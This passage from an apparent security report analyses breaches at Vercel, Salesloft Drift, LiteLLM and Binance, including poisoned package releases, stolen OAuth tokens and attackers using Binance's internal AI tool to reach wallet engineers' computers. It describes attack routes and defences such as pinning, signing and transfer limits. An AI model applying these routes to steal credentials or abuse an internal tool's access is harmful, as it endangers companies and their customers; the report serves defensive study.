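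Vercel later replaced the switch with a choice between two types, according to its *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types*. Team members can read a saved "Config" value, but they can only replace a "Secret". The same update added a policy that requires a secret's live value to differ from its values elsewhere, which addresses the copied password. It also retired an older policy that had forced every variable to be sensitive, even those that weren't secret. The new names are clearer because developers choose based on what a value is instead of whether it needs extra care, but the system still depends on them to choose correctly.

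A customer's program has to receive even a correctly marked secret, such as the password it needs to open a database. Marking the secret would therefore not protect it from an attacker who could change the program.

### Confirmed losses and a seller's claims

Around April 2026, someone using the name of the well-known criminal group ShinyHunters offered to sell what they said was Vercel's data for $2 million. The offer listed much more than Vercel has confirmed.

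| Subject | What Vercel has confirmed | What the seller claimed to have |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' secrets | Unmarked values of a "limited subset" of customers, and a small number of further accounts found later | API keys, in an unstated quantity |
| Employees | The takeover of one employee's Google and Vercel accounts | About 580 employee records |
| Software | No tampering with the packages it publishes | Source code, and tokens for GitHub and the package registry npm |
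| Internal communications | Nothing | Internal messages and access to a project-tracking tool |

Known members of ShinyHunters denied involvement, and Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, thought the seller was probably an impostor. An impostor could still have real data, but the seller's individual claims remain unconfirmed, and Vercel's bulletin does not discuss them.

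The claim about npm tokens would have been the most serious for outsiders. Vercel maintains Next.js, a widely used framework for building websites, and anyone able to publish a tampered version of a popular package can reach the companies that install it. Attackers did this in March with LiteLLM, a widely used AI gateway. Vercel checked its packages with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket, and found no tampering.

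Vercel has never published the number of affected customers. According to CyberScoop, Vercel's investigators searched nearly a petabyte of logs and found two more sets of compromised accounts. One set belonged to the same incident, while the other showed signs of compromise that did not seem to have started on Vercel's systems. Rauch said the attacker had been active beyond Context.ai, and that threat intelligence pointed to malware spread to computers to search for keys to Vercel and other providers. Vercel declared the incident closed on 16 October 2026, almost six months after disclosing it.

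Accounts differ on when the intrusion began. Trend Micro first dated it to around June 2024, a year before Context.ai launched AI Office Suite. On 21 April, Trend Micro changed the date to February 2026, which cut the estimated length of the intrusion from 22 months to about two, and apologised for overstating how many customers' secrets were exposed. Hudson Rock also dates the malware infection to February. Trend Micro lists the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's statement among its sources, but that statement doesn't mention malware, only the March intrusion into Context.ai's servers. Vercel has not said when the attacker first entered its own systems, so the two-month estimate covers the whole attack chain, not the time that customers' secrets were exposed.

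On 10 April, nine days before the disclosure, OpenAI warned a Vercel customer that one of their API keys had leaked. The customer said that the key had never existed anywhere except on Vercel. If that is right, the key was probably in circulation before the customer knew that Vercel had a problem. This is a single report, and it does not show that Vercel knew on 10 April. It is still a good reason for companies to take such warnings seriously, because the leak may be at a supplier that has not noticed it.

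After the disclosure, affected customers had to check their environment variables and replace any exposed secrets. Trend Micro estimates that a Vercel project commonly has 10 to 30 of these variables, so a company with 50 projects might have 500 to 1,500 to check. If a database password was stolen, deleting the project would not help, because the database would still accept the password. The customer has to create a new password, store it with Vercel, redeploy the application so that it uses the new password, and then cancel the old one, which the attacker can use until it is canceled.

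The work also spread to other suppliers and their customers. Upstash provides databases that many developers connect to applications on Vercel. In *Using Upstash on Vercel?*, Kavlak (2026) told those developers to replace their Upstash credentials as well, although nobody had broken into Upstash. People whose names and addresses are in such a database may know the shop they bought from, but they probably don't know which company hosts its website, and they are even less likely to know about the AI tool that one of the hosting company's employees tried.

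### Salesloft Drift: the same weakness in tools that companies had chosen

Eight months earlier, a similar theft had affected many more companies. Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including Drift, an AI chat agent. Companies connect Drift to Salesforce, where they keep records of their customers, sales and support requests.

According to Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an attacker used stolen Drift tokens from at least 8 to 18 August 2025 to export large amounts of data from Salesforce customers. The attacker then searched the exports for more credentials, including Amazon access keys and passwords. Support requests are a likely source of these, because people sometimes paste a password into their description of a technical problem. The theft did not result from a flaw in Salesforce's core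 platform, which gave the attacker the access that the tokens authorized.

The often-repeated figure of more than 700 victims comes from Google's threat intelligence group, which described the organisations as "potentially impacted" (The Hacker News, 2025), so it is not a count of companies that lost data.

The Drift theft shows that formally adopting a tool doesn't solve the problem. These companies had chosen to connect Drift, so they could have listed Salesloft as a supplier and asked about its security. They would still have been exposed, because Salesloft held the tokens. A review before purchase can reduce the number of such suppliers and the access each one gets, but it can't prevent a break-in at a supplier that passed the review.

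A company that knew it used Drift could still misjudge which of its systems were exposed through it. Salesloft initially indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Two days after publishing its report, Google found that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

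Two things did limit the attacker's access. At each company, the email tokens opened only the accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce also revoked all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens, which ended access through them for every customer at once. Revoking tokens centrally is much faster than waiting for hundreds of companies to act, but it cannot recover data the attacker has already exported or cancel the passwords in that data.

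### Was the AI incidental?

The Vercel breach was arguably ordinary credential theft involving a supplier that happened to sell AI. None of the published accounts mentions a prompt injection or a misled agent. The attacker apparently used malware, copied tokens and a valid account. Forrester's *Game Over For Trust* accordingly presents the breach as a lesson about companies trusting too many online services.

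An older breach supports the objection. In January 2023, CircleCI, whose service builds and tests customers' software, disclosed that an attacker had used malware on an employee's device to steal a login session and had then taken customers' secrets from its internal systems. Trend Micro calls the pattern nearly identical to that of the Vercel breach. No AI tool was involved, and CircleCI also had to ask customers to replace every secret they had stored with it.

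Rauch said he strongly suspected that AI had "significantly accelerated" the attackers, citing their speed and their knowledge of Vercel. Trend Micro points out that ordinary scripts could explain part of the speed, and Vercel has published no evidence that would confirm or rule out his suspicion. Even if the attackers used AI, that would not show whether Context.ai's product made the breach more likely.

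Jaime Blasco, chief technology officer of Nudge Security, agreed that "none of this required a novel AI attack technique" but argued that agents make such thefts worse, because their suppliers collect broad permissions for many applications and are often young companies without mature security. The permissions may be broad because developers cannot predict which files or messages an agent will need. A program that converts documents into slides needs only the documents a user selects, but an agent is supposed to carry out whatever the user asks next, in any of several applications, so its developers have an incentive to request access to all the files and messages in them.

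The evidence for this reply is thin, consisting mainly of one "Allow All" grant and the opinion of an executive whose company sells tools for monitoring OAuth grants. Drift is a weaker example than it looks, since a conventional chatbot that recorded sales enquiries would also need access to Salesforce. Plenty of software without AI asks for more access than it needs.

AI therefore seems to have been incidental to how the attacker got in, but it may have contributed to how much access the stolen token gave. Any tool with the same permissions, breached in the same way, would have exposed the employee's account equally. It is unclear whether the employee would have given a simpler tool such broad permissions. It is also unclear whether narrower permissions would have stopped the attacker, because Vercel has not explained how the attacker got from the Google account to the Vercel account. Whether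 AI assistants generally request broader permissions than they need is easier to test. Researchers could compare the permissions they request with those requested by conventional applications for similar work, and count how many the assistants use.

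## LiteLLM: two poisoned releases of a widely used AI gateway

The Vercel attacker took keys that customers had stored with a supplier. Companies can also lose keys through software they run on their own servers. In 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source program that sits between a company's applications and the AI models they use.

Model providers use different request formats. According to LiteLLM's documentation, an application can write every request in OpenAI's format, and LiteLLM translates it for more than 100 models. Programmers can build LiteLLM into an application as a library, or a company can run it as a gateway, a shared server that connects all its applications to the models. If the invoice company had such a gateway, its reader, matcher and payer would all depend on it.

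The gateway needs a key for each provider, and often credentials for the company's cloud accounts. Someone who breaks into it can get all of these at once. LiteLLM also has over 95 million downloads a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog.

A company whose mission-critical agents use the gateway also needs it to stay up. In September 2026, without any attack, a memory fault in LiteLLM repeatedly crashed one customer's gateway servers. Thousands of requests failed, according to LiteLLM's incident report.

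### From a security scanner to a poisoned package

The March attack began with Trivy, a free scanner that searches software for known security flaws. Many developers run it in their release pipeline, the automated system that tests, builds and publishes their software. On 19 March a group known as TeamPCP used a service account belonging to Trivy's developers to publish a malicious version. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the group also tampered with 75 of the 76 version tags of Trivy's add-on for GitHub, where developers store and review code. A tag is a name that points to one version of the code, and anyone with enough access can change which version it points to. Pipelines set to use an older version by its tag could therefore run the malicious code.

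LiteLLM's pipeline used the scanner Trivy without specifying a version. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, name two further causes: all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, and that environment permanently held the credentials for publishing releases. Trivy only needed to read the code, but it could also read the credential for the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public store from which Python programmers download packages.

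At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers used the stolen credential to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI. They uploaded 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. PyPI accepted both because the credential was valid. The uploads bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline, and the source code on GitHub stayed clean, so a customer who reviewed that code would have found nothing wrong.

Both versions collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the gateway. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, even for a program that doesn't use LiteLLM. This let the attackers reach more secrets, but it also exposed the attack. The malicious code started a new Python process, which ran the file again and started another, until the computer ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*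 describes the crash as an unintended side effect.

Callum McMahon of FutureSearch found the file while investigating a frozen computer. Without the attackers' mistake, the theft might have continued for much longer. Users had trouble getting confirmation from LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that the owner's account closed the public report on GitHub as "not planned" while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the maintainer's accounts.

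Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* gives about 40 minutes, and the timeline in Future AGI's *LiteLLM Compromised* gives 46, ending when PyPI quarantined the packages at about 11:25. Other accounts give two to three hours. Despite its shorter estimate, LiteLLM warns everyone who installed or upgraded it before 16:00 UTC, by which time PyPI had deleted the packages. A company deciding whether to replace its keys should use the 16:00 cutoff, since replacing keys unnecessarily usually does less harm than leaving a stolen one in use.

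### How companies installed LiteLLM without choosing it

According to *Anatomy of a supply chain attack*, McMahon was testing an MCP plugin for the code editor Cursor. The installer automatically fetched LiteLLM, a transitive dependency, because the plugin needed it. LiteLLM's notice lists agent frameworks, MCP servers and orchestration tools as ways the package could be installed unnoticed.

The developer of an agent framework lists the packages it needs, often accepting any version or any version above a minimum. When a company builds its software, the installer downloads those packages and the packages they need in turn, normally picking the newest version that every list allows. Suppose the invoice company's matcher uses a framework that needs LiteLLM, and the company builds the matcher at 11:00 UTC on 24 March without specifying exact versions. The installer picks LiteLLM 1.82.8, though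 nobody at the company has decided to trust the new release and perhaps nobody there has heard of LiteLLM.

Companies that built software more frequently were more likely to install a poisoned release. A build at a random time of day has a 46/1,440 chance (about 3%) of falling within a 46-minute window. With 50 builds at independent random times, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 46/1,440)⁵⁰, or about 80%.

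The poisoned releases did not affect LiteLLM's official container image, a file that packages the program with everything it needs to run. LiteLLM built the image from a list of exact versions, a practice called pinning, so the build did not fetch the newest releases from PyPI. Companies that built their own images without pinning LiteLLM while the poisoned releases were available did not have this protection.

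A pin also has to refer to something that an attacker cannot change. The tampered Trivy tags were version names, and a pipeline pinned to one of them could still have run the malicious code. A hash is safer because it is calculated from a file's contents and changes when they do. Pins also have to cover indirect dependencies, which are the packages that other packages bring in. The invoice company could pin its agent framework and still receive a new LiteLLM unless it kept a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package, direct or indirect.

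### Exposed organisations and Mercor

According to the summary of Ofonagoro's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026), the releases "may have exposed" credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, though the headline states this as fact. Like the figure of 700 for the Drift theft, the 2,500 figure is not a count of confirmed breaches. At some organisations, the malicious code may have run on a computer that held nothing useful, or the attackers may never have tried the keys they took.

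Mercor, which recruits specialists to produce training data for AI developers, confirmed a security incident linked to the LiteLLM compromise. Meta reportedly paused its work with Mercor afterwards. Confidential client material held by Mercor could have been at risk even if the client didn't use LiteLLM itself. Mercor's recruits were in a weaker position than its clients, because they had to give the company personal details to get work and had no practical way to check what software it ran.

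TeamPCP attacked common developer tools, and LiteLLM was one of the projects that used them. Trend Micro found that the campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure. A company could therefore be at risk even if the attackers had no particular interest in it.

### October: the rebuilt pipeline publishes malware

LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline within a week of the March attack. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes separate environments for security scans, a separate repository for releases, and signed container images. The new pipeline also published to PyPI without a long-lived credential.

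On 21 October 2026 this pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. LiteLLM's root-cause analysis (LiteLLM, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at the company mistakenly put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to LiteLLM's own installation of its Agent Platform, an experimental system whose agents proposed changes to code on GitHub. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key, so any copy of it still worked.

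The agents needed a GitHub token to submit proposed changes for review. LiteLLM had given the platform an OAuth token from the account of its GitHub organisation's owner, without narrowing the token's permissions. The token could alter every repository and switch off the rules that required a review. GitHub also accepted it for sensitive actions without requiring a second factor.

An attacker used the master key on 10 October, 136 days after the mistake, and took the owner's token. LiteLLM's account mentions no prompt injection, and the attacker did not need to mislead an agent. But the agent platform was the reason one forgotten key gave access to such a powerful token.

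The attacker next added automated jobs to LiteLLM's internal repositories to collect any secrets available to the pipeline, including similar tokens belonging to two engineers. Zanki (2026) reports in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* that the security company Socket found traces of these jobs. After March, LiteLLM had planned to reduce the number of sensitive settings in its pipeline, but evidently too many remained.

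The attacker first tried to make the separate release repository build from a malicious repository but could not get the change approved. The attacker then used the owner's token to disable the restriction.

A release also normally needed an engineer to start it and a special account, tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, to approve it. That same week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release, because it wanted to publish more often and add fixes to older versions. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another, as Arghire's *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (2026) also reports.

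Keeping the two-engineer rule strict might not have stopped the attacker, who LiteLLM acknowledges could have used the owner's token to relax or remove it. By Zhu and colleagues' measure, the rule nominally had an authority cut of two signers, but the actual cut is one if one person can change the rule alone. In its first statement, LiteLLM said the attacker had defeated "multiple independent security controls", but the root-cause analysis suggests that they were not independent, because a single token could override several of them. LiteLLM has since warned that parts of its early account were inaccurate or incomplete.

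| Reform after March | What it was meant to stop | What happened in October |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated environments for tests and scans | A hostile tool reading the publishing credentials | The attacker took other secrets through new jobs in internal repositories |
| Separate release repository | An intruder in the main code reaching the release process | It blocked the first attempt, until the attacker disabled its restrictions |
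| No long-lived PyPI credential | Uploads with a stolen credential | The attacker had the real pipeline do the upload |
| Release tags that nobody can move | Replacement of a release after publication | The release was malicious from the start |
| Signed container images | Images from an impostor | The real pipeline signed the malicious image |

Most of these reforms addressed the March attack well. They protected the pipeline from its tools and from outsiders, but the owner's account could still change the pipeline.

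### What the October release reached

The pipeline published the malicious version at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00 and had the PyPI version frozen by 13:23. Removing the container images took until 14:20, because LiteLLM first had to wake the people with access to them.

This time the official images were affected too. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) reports that three general tags, "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable", pointed to malicious images. Somebody at LiteLLM, or anybody with their access, can point such a tag at a different image, so following "main-stable" was less safe than a company may have thought. A company that had pinned an earlier image by its hash would have kept running that image.

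The malicious code again ran whenever Python started. Besides passwords and cloud keys, it took the provider keys from the gateway's own database. The cloud security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). One company's build servers can download the same package many times, so this is not a count of victims.

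The evidence that somebody used the stolen keys is stronger. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals do this to run models at somebody else's expense. As of 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. LiteLLM reported that customers on its private enterprise release were unaffected.

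Australian police have charged two men whom they allege to be members of TeamPCP, but nobody has publicly identified the October attacker.

### What a signature proves

To sign releases, a developer creates a private key s, which stays secret, and a matching public key k, which anyone can have. The developer's software calculates a signature σ from the private key and the file m. A user can then check

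Verify(k, m, σ) = 1.

If the check succeeds, somebody able to use s signed this file, and nobody has changed it since. This is useful when the file has passed through servers that the user does not trust. The check does not show who told the pipeline to build the file, whether engineers reviewed the code in it, or whether it is safe to run.

The attackers uploaded the March packages without using LiteLLM's pipeline, so users who required a valid signature would have rejected them, as long as the signing key was not stored in the same shared environment as the PyPI credential. The October image would have passed the same check, and users who verified it would have trusted it more.

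LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and switched to "keyless" signing on 15 November. The pipeline now proves its identity when it signs and receives a short-lived certificate, so there is no stored key to steal. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* reproduces instructions for checking that a signature came from the release workflow in a repository called "project-releaser". This appears to be the repository the attacker altered in October. If so, a similar attack would produce a signature that passes the check. Keyless signing is still an improvement, but it protects against key theft, which the October attacker did not need.

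A different check, comparing each published package with the matching code on GitHub, might have caught both attacks. LiteLLM audited its older releases this way after March. The March packages contained code that the public repository lacked, and the October release came from a different repository. The comparison is harder for compiled files, which a program has translated into machine code, and LiteLLM describes the October malware as compiled. The comparison also has to run where the repository's owner cannot switch it off, such as at a customer or an outside auditor.

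### Old versions, late fixes and fewer packages

In March, LiteLLM advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a later one. This advice was sensible at the time but became dangerous within weeks. At the end of April, LiteLLM announced a SQL injection flaw in the part of the gateway that checks callers' keys. The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, including both 1.82.6 and the first clean release after the attack. Security Affairs reports that attackers exploited it 36 hours after its disclosure.

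The three events suggest quite different habits.

| Update policy | March release | April flaw | October release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the newest version at every build | Exposed if a build fell in the window | Fixed at the first build after the update | Exposed if a build fell in the window |
| Stay on 1.82.6 | Safe | Exposed | Safe |
| Wait one day before each update | Safe | Fixed before the reported attacks | Safe |
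| Wait one month before each update | Safe | Probably exposed | Safe |
| Call model providers directly, without LiteLLM | Safe | Unaffected | Safe |

Among the policies that keep LiteLLM, waiting one day before installing a new release does best. PyPI and LiteLLM removed the malicious releases within hours, while attackers took a day and a half to exploit the April flaw. LiteLLM released the fix before it announced the flaw, so users who counted the day from the release could install the fix sooner than those who counted from the announcement.

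But three events are a small sample, and the policy relies on somebody else to find the problem. McMahon found the March release because the malware crashed a computer. Malware that caused no noticeable problems for a week would get past a one-day delay. Attackers may also get faster at exploiting published flaws. LiteLLM (2026) argues that, with AI agents, attackers can immediately use a public fix to work out how to exploit the flaw before users have upgraded.

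For that reason LiteLLM opened a private registry in November, which gives some organisations early access to fixes for the most severe flaws. LiteLLM still publishes every fix, but everyone else gets the most urgent ones later. An outsider discovered the March attack, and outside researchers may find it harder to inspect a package that only some organisations can download.

Delaying updates to avoid poisoned releases can also delay fixes. FutureSearch's engineers had got into the habit of staying a release or two behind, partly because of the March attack. They later deployed a version of LiteLLM with a billing problem that a newer version had fixed three weeks earlier. FutureSearch was missing billing data as a result, but a company with the same habit could as easily miss a security fix.

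LiteLLM's pace of development makes long delays in upgrading especially risky. Dholakia and Jaffer's *August Townhall Updates* reports 79 security fixes in one month. LiteLLM adds fixes only to its four most recent release lines and recommends that anyone on a version more than a month old upgrade. A company that wants to update its software only twice a year can hardly keep up. In November LiteLLM announced a pilot of a long-term support version, which should help such companies if it delivers fixes without frequent new features.

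Urgent fixes also need a different route from routine updates. On 15 October, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) reported advice to patch LiteLLM immediately. A company could have done so by pinning the fixed version by its hash or by setting its servers to follow "latest". Either would have closed the flaws that week, but servers following "latest" could have installed the malicious image six days later.

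Using fewer packages avoids some of these choices. In May, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages, including one that the AI company Mistral provides for calling its models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on that attack explains that LiteLLM was unaffected because it calls Mistral's service directly and never installs the package. The drawback is that LiteLLM's engineers have to write and maintain the code for those calls themselves.

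A company could treat LiteLLM the same way. If its agents use one provider, calling that provider directly takes little code and removes the gateway from the attack surface. A company with dozens of applications and several providers would lose more by dropping the gateway, because it would have to spread its keys across them and would no longer have a common place to set budgets and keep logs. Dropping tools can also remove protection. Without Trivy, LiteLLM would have avoided the March attack but would have needed another way to look for known flaws.

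The October attack on LiteLLM began with the project's own key and token, so using fewer outside packages would not have prevented it. For a company that depends on LiteLLM, a reasonable compromise is to pin every package by its hash, wait a day before routine updates and let a named person approve urgent fixes sooner. Automatically inspecting packages before agents can install them may catch some of what the delay misses. The company should also give each application its own provider key with a spending limit. It can then cancel a stolen key without stopping every agent, and the limit caps what a thief can spend before anyone notices.

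## Binance: an internal AI tool on the path to customers' funds

On 29 October 2026, eight days after that month's malicious LiteLLM release, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, an exchange where customers trade and keep cryptocurrency. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) describes it as possibly the largest financial theft ever. The attackers got into one engineer's computer through a fake job interview, then used an internal Binance AI tool to get into the computers of two engineers who worked on its wallets, the accounts that hold the cryptocurrency. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI blames a North Korean group called TraderTraitor and that North Korea denies it.

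### From a job interview to the wallets

Nearly everything known about the attack comes from Binance. Its first notice, *Security Incident Update*, appeared within hours of the theft and suggested that an engineer's laptop had been the way in. In a longer report on 3 November, Binance (2026) traced the preparations to June and called its findings initial.

In June an engineer on the wallet team, whom the report calls A, wanted to install an AI coding tool. A clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that developers use to install other software on Apple computers. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed A's credentials, but the attackers had already learned what A's job was and who A's colleagues were.

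*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) goes too far in blaming the theft on "vibe coding", which means programming by giving instructions to an AI. The tampered program was Homebrew, which developers install for many purposes, and nothing published connects the coding tool A wanted with the internal AI tool that the attackers used in October.

In September someone posing as a project director contacted another engineer, B, through a genuine job site where B's profile mentioned Binance. B had a video interview with a supposed HR representative, then a second interview with the supposed chief executive, who did not work for any real company. Near the end of that interview, B received a programming assignment and downloaded it to a work computer. According to *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026), the assignment installed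 malware that B's security software missed. The malware replaced part of a legitimate development tool and took commands from the attackers.

On 20 October the attackers used B's computer to access the internal AI tool, and used the tool to compromise the computers of A and of C, who develops wallet software. On A's computer they found a token for deploying containers (packaged programs). Changing A's credentials in June could not prevent this, because the attackers took the token from the computer A was using in October.

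Between 17:15 and 19:56 on 29 October, the attackers logged on to C's computer, deployed a container with A's credentials and started a malicious script. The first money left at 20:05 UTC, and within four minutes the attackers had taken 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets.

### What is known about the AI tool

The AI tool is the least documented part of the route.

| Question | Published accounts |
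|---|---|
| Whose tool was it? | Binance's own, for internal use |
| How did the attackers get to it? | Through B's computer, on 20 October |
| What did they gain? | Control of the computers of A and C |
| What did Binance do afterwards? | It rebuilt the tool and its access controls |
| What did employees use it for? | Not explained |
| Was it an agent, able to carry out actions, or did it only answer questions? | Not explained |
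| Did it act with B's permissions or with its own? | Not explained |
| How did it give access to colleagues' computers? | Not explained |

Some summaries give the tool a larger role than the known facts support. Constantin's article opens with attackers using it to take control of the wallets, but in the article's chronology the tool reached only the two developers' systems. The attackers still needed A's token, and nine days passed before the theft. Richard Teng, Binance's co-chief executive, mentioned "AI techniques" in a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews in $6.3 Billion Heist* (2026), which could mean the internal tool or AI that the attackers brought themselves. Binance's report specifically lists "compromised internal AI tooling".

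The tool was a confused deputy if it had permissions that B lacked and used them at the request of whoever controlled B's account. If it merely delivered a file that A and C opened, it played much the same role as email. If it stored passwords that the attackers copied, they may not have needed the AI model. The published details don't show which of these happened, and a company would have to protect its own tool differently in each case.

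Binance is withholding some technical details so that other attackers can't use them. That is reasonable, but it also keeps other companies from learning whether their tools have the same weakness. An outside review may fill some of the gaps. Bulusu (2026), in *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*, reports that Binance has hired Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains to examine its security procedures.

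The trust boundary between B and two colleagues, A and C, clearly failed. The attackers fooled B from outside, then used the AI tool to reach A and C, who worked closer to the money and had job titles that mentioned wallets, unlike B. In the terms used for the invoice company, B's effective reach included the permissions of A and C. Other companies can look for the same problem without knowing how Binance's tool worked, by listing the colleagues' computers, files and accounts that an ordinary user could change through each internal AI tool.

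### How permission to deploy became permission to pay

Binance pays withdrawals from hot wallets, which stay connected to the internet so that payments can go out quickly. A cryptocurrency network accepts a transfer if it is signed with the wallet's private key, and no bank can reverse the transfer later. The internal service that produces these signatures is mission-critical, because anyone who can make it sign any transfer they like can empty the wallets.

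Binance seems to have protected the keys themselves well. It used multi-party computation (MPC), in which several parties each hold a share of a key and produce signatures together, so the whole key never exists in one place. Binance said in its first notice that it had found no evidence that a private key had leaked. The attackers did not need one because they got the signing service to sign transactions "outside the normal withdrawal process". Splitting a key among several machines does not add an independent check on transactions if all of them sign whatever the service sends. Similarly, the October attacker at LiteLLM got the real pipeline to sign the malware without stealing a signing key.

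A developer's credentials were enough because they let the attackers run a program that could reach the signing service. Published accounts do not explain why the service accepted that program's requests, but no check there stopped transfers that no customer had asked for. Binance is now reviewing its "signing policy coverage", which suggests that it had rules about what the service could sign but that they did not cover every request.

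If a newly deployed program can request signatures, permission to deploy containers is in effect permission to pay out money, because whoever deploys the program decides what it requests. Keeping developer access separate from signing authority requires a check in the signing service that developers cannot change. For example, the service could sign a transfer only if the amount and destination match a withdrawal in a database that the wallet developers cannot edit. A developer, or a thief with the developer's token, could still deploy code that delays customers' withdrawals, but that code could not send their money to a stranger.

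This separation makes some work slower. Engineers sometimes have to move money for reasons other than a withdrawal, such as refilling a wallet, and each of these cases needs its own rule or another person's approval. In an emergency they may also need a signature quickly, as Binance's engineers did that evening.

### Why transfers continued after Binance halted withdrawals

Binance received an internal alert after the first large transfers, and it then suspended withdrawals. However, the attackers also used the signing service to give themselves standing permission to act for one of Binance's hot wallets. They did this through EIP-7702, a feature of Ethereum, the network behind the cryptocurrency ether. The feature lets an account authorise a smart contract, a program that runs on the network, to act for it, and the attackers had the service authorise a contract they controlled.

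From then on, the contract could move assets out of that wallet without going through Binance's withdrawal system. Suspending withdrawals and shutting down the hot-wallet services did not stop it, because the permission existed on the Ethereum network. Similarly, any copied tokens had remained valid after Context.ai shut down its servers.

To cancel the permission, Binance had to authorise a change from the same wallet. MPC slowed this down because nobody had a single key that could authorise the change immediately, so the team had to develop a special procedure. Binance cleared the permission at 00:10 UTC, four hours and five minutes after the first transfers. The last unauthorised transfer, of 2,961.9 ether, had become final at 23:56, although the attackers had submitted it earlier.

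An emergency procedure prepared in advance would probably have been faster. Staff could have a separate authority that can only cancel permissions. Using it could require few approvals, because a thief who stole it could interrupt the exchange's business but not take its funds.

Even so, a faster response would have saved only part of the money. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that most of it left within about 20 minutes, or more than $150 million a minute. People can hardly investigate an alert and stop a payment system that quickly, so the signing service has to limit the loss.

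### A transfer limit and a second approver

Suppose an exchange has $6 billion in hot wallets, including $1 billion in one Ethereum wallet, and needs four hours to stop an attacker who controls its signing service's requests. The service may sign transfers worth at most $50 million in any one-hour period. The attacker can use up this allowance four times, so the largest possible loss through transfers is

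4 × $50 million = $200 million.

The limit has to apply to the total transferred from all wallets, just as the invoice company's limit has to apply to its total payments. If the cap were $10 million on each transfer, the attacker could get around it by sending 600 transfers. The service also has to refuse standing permissions of the kind used against Binance. Otherwise the attacker could take $200 million from the other wallets by ordinary transfers and the whole $1 billion from the Ethereum wallet through a smart contract.

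A limit of $50 million an hour would delay real customers' withdrawals. After the theft, Binance's customers withdrew a net $4.72 billion, according to International Business Times UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026). Paying that out under the limit would take more than 94 hours. The exchange therefore needs a second approver who can release larger amounts after checking them against customers' requests.

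| Rule at the signing service | Largest loss in four hours |
|---|---|
| No limit | $6 billion |
| $10 million per transfer | $6 billion |
| $50 million an hour for transfers, standing permissions allowed | $1.2 billion |
| $50 million an hour, standing permissions refused | $200 million |
| The same, with an independent approver for larger amounts | $200 million |
| The same, but the attacker also controls the approver's computer | $6 billion |

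An independent approver lets customers withdraw more than $50 million an hour while still holding the attacker to that limit. In OpenAI's terms, the maximum completed effect falls from $6 billion to $200 million. These figures are invented, and Binance's actual limits are not public, so the example does not estimate what Binance would have lost.

The last row is the most relevant to the AI tool. By 29 October the attackers had compromised three engineers' computers. If the rule had required C to request a large transfer and A to approve it, the attackers might have been able to do both. Zhu and colleagues would count two signers in that rule's authority cut, but the attackers had compromised both engineers' computers through the same tool. An internal AI tool can therefore weaken a payment rule even without access to the payment system. The approver should work from a device that the company's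 shared tools cannot control, and see the amount and destination there before deciding.

### Would an ordinary remote-administration tool have worked as well?

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that the victim's own AI was the only new element in the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the others: a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," Segal said. Segal thinks security experts have spent years asking what attackers can do with AI but have paid little attention to what attackers can do with the AI that companies use.

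Segal also calls this the first large incident in which that second question appears in the public record. Earlier the same month, an attacker had obtained a powerful token from LiteLLM's agent platform, but any program could have stored that token. Binance's case is different if the attackers used something its AI tool could do, which is likely but not established.

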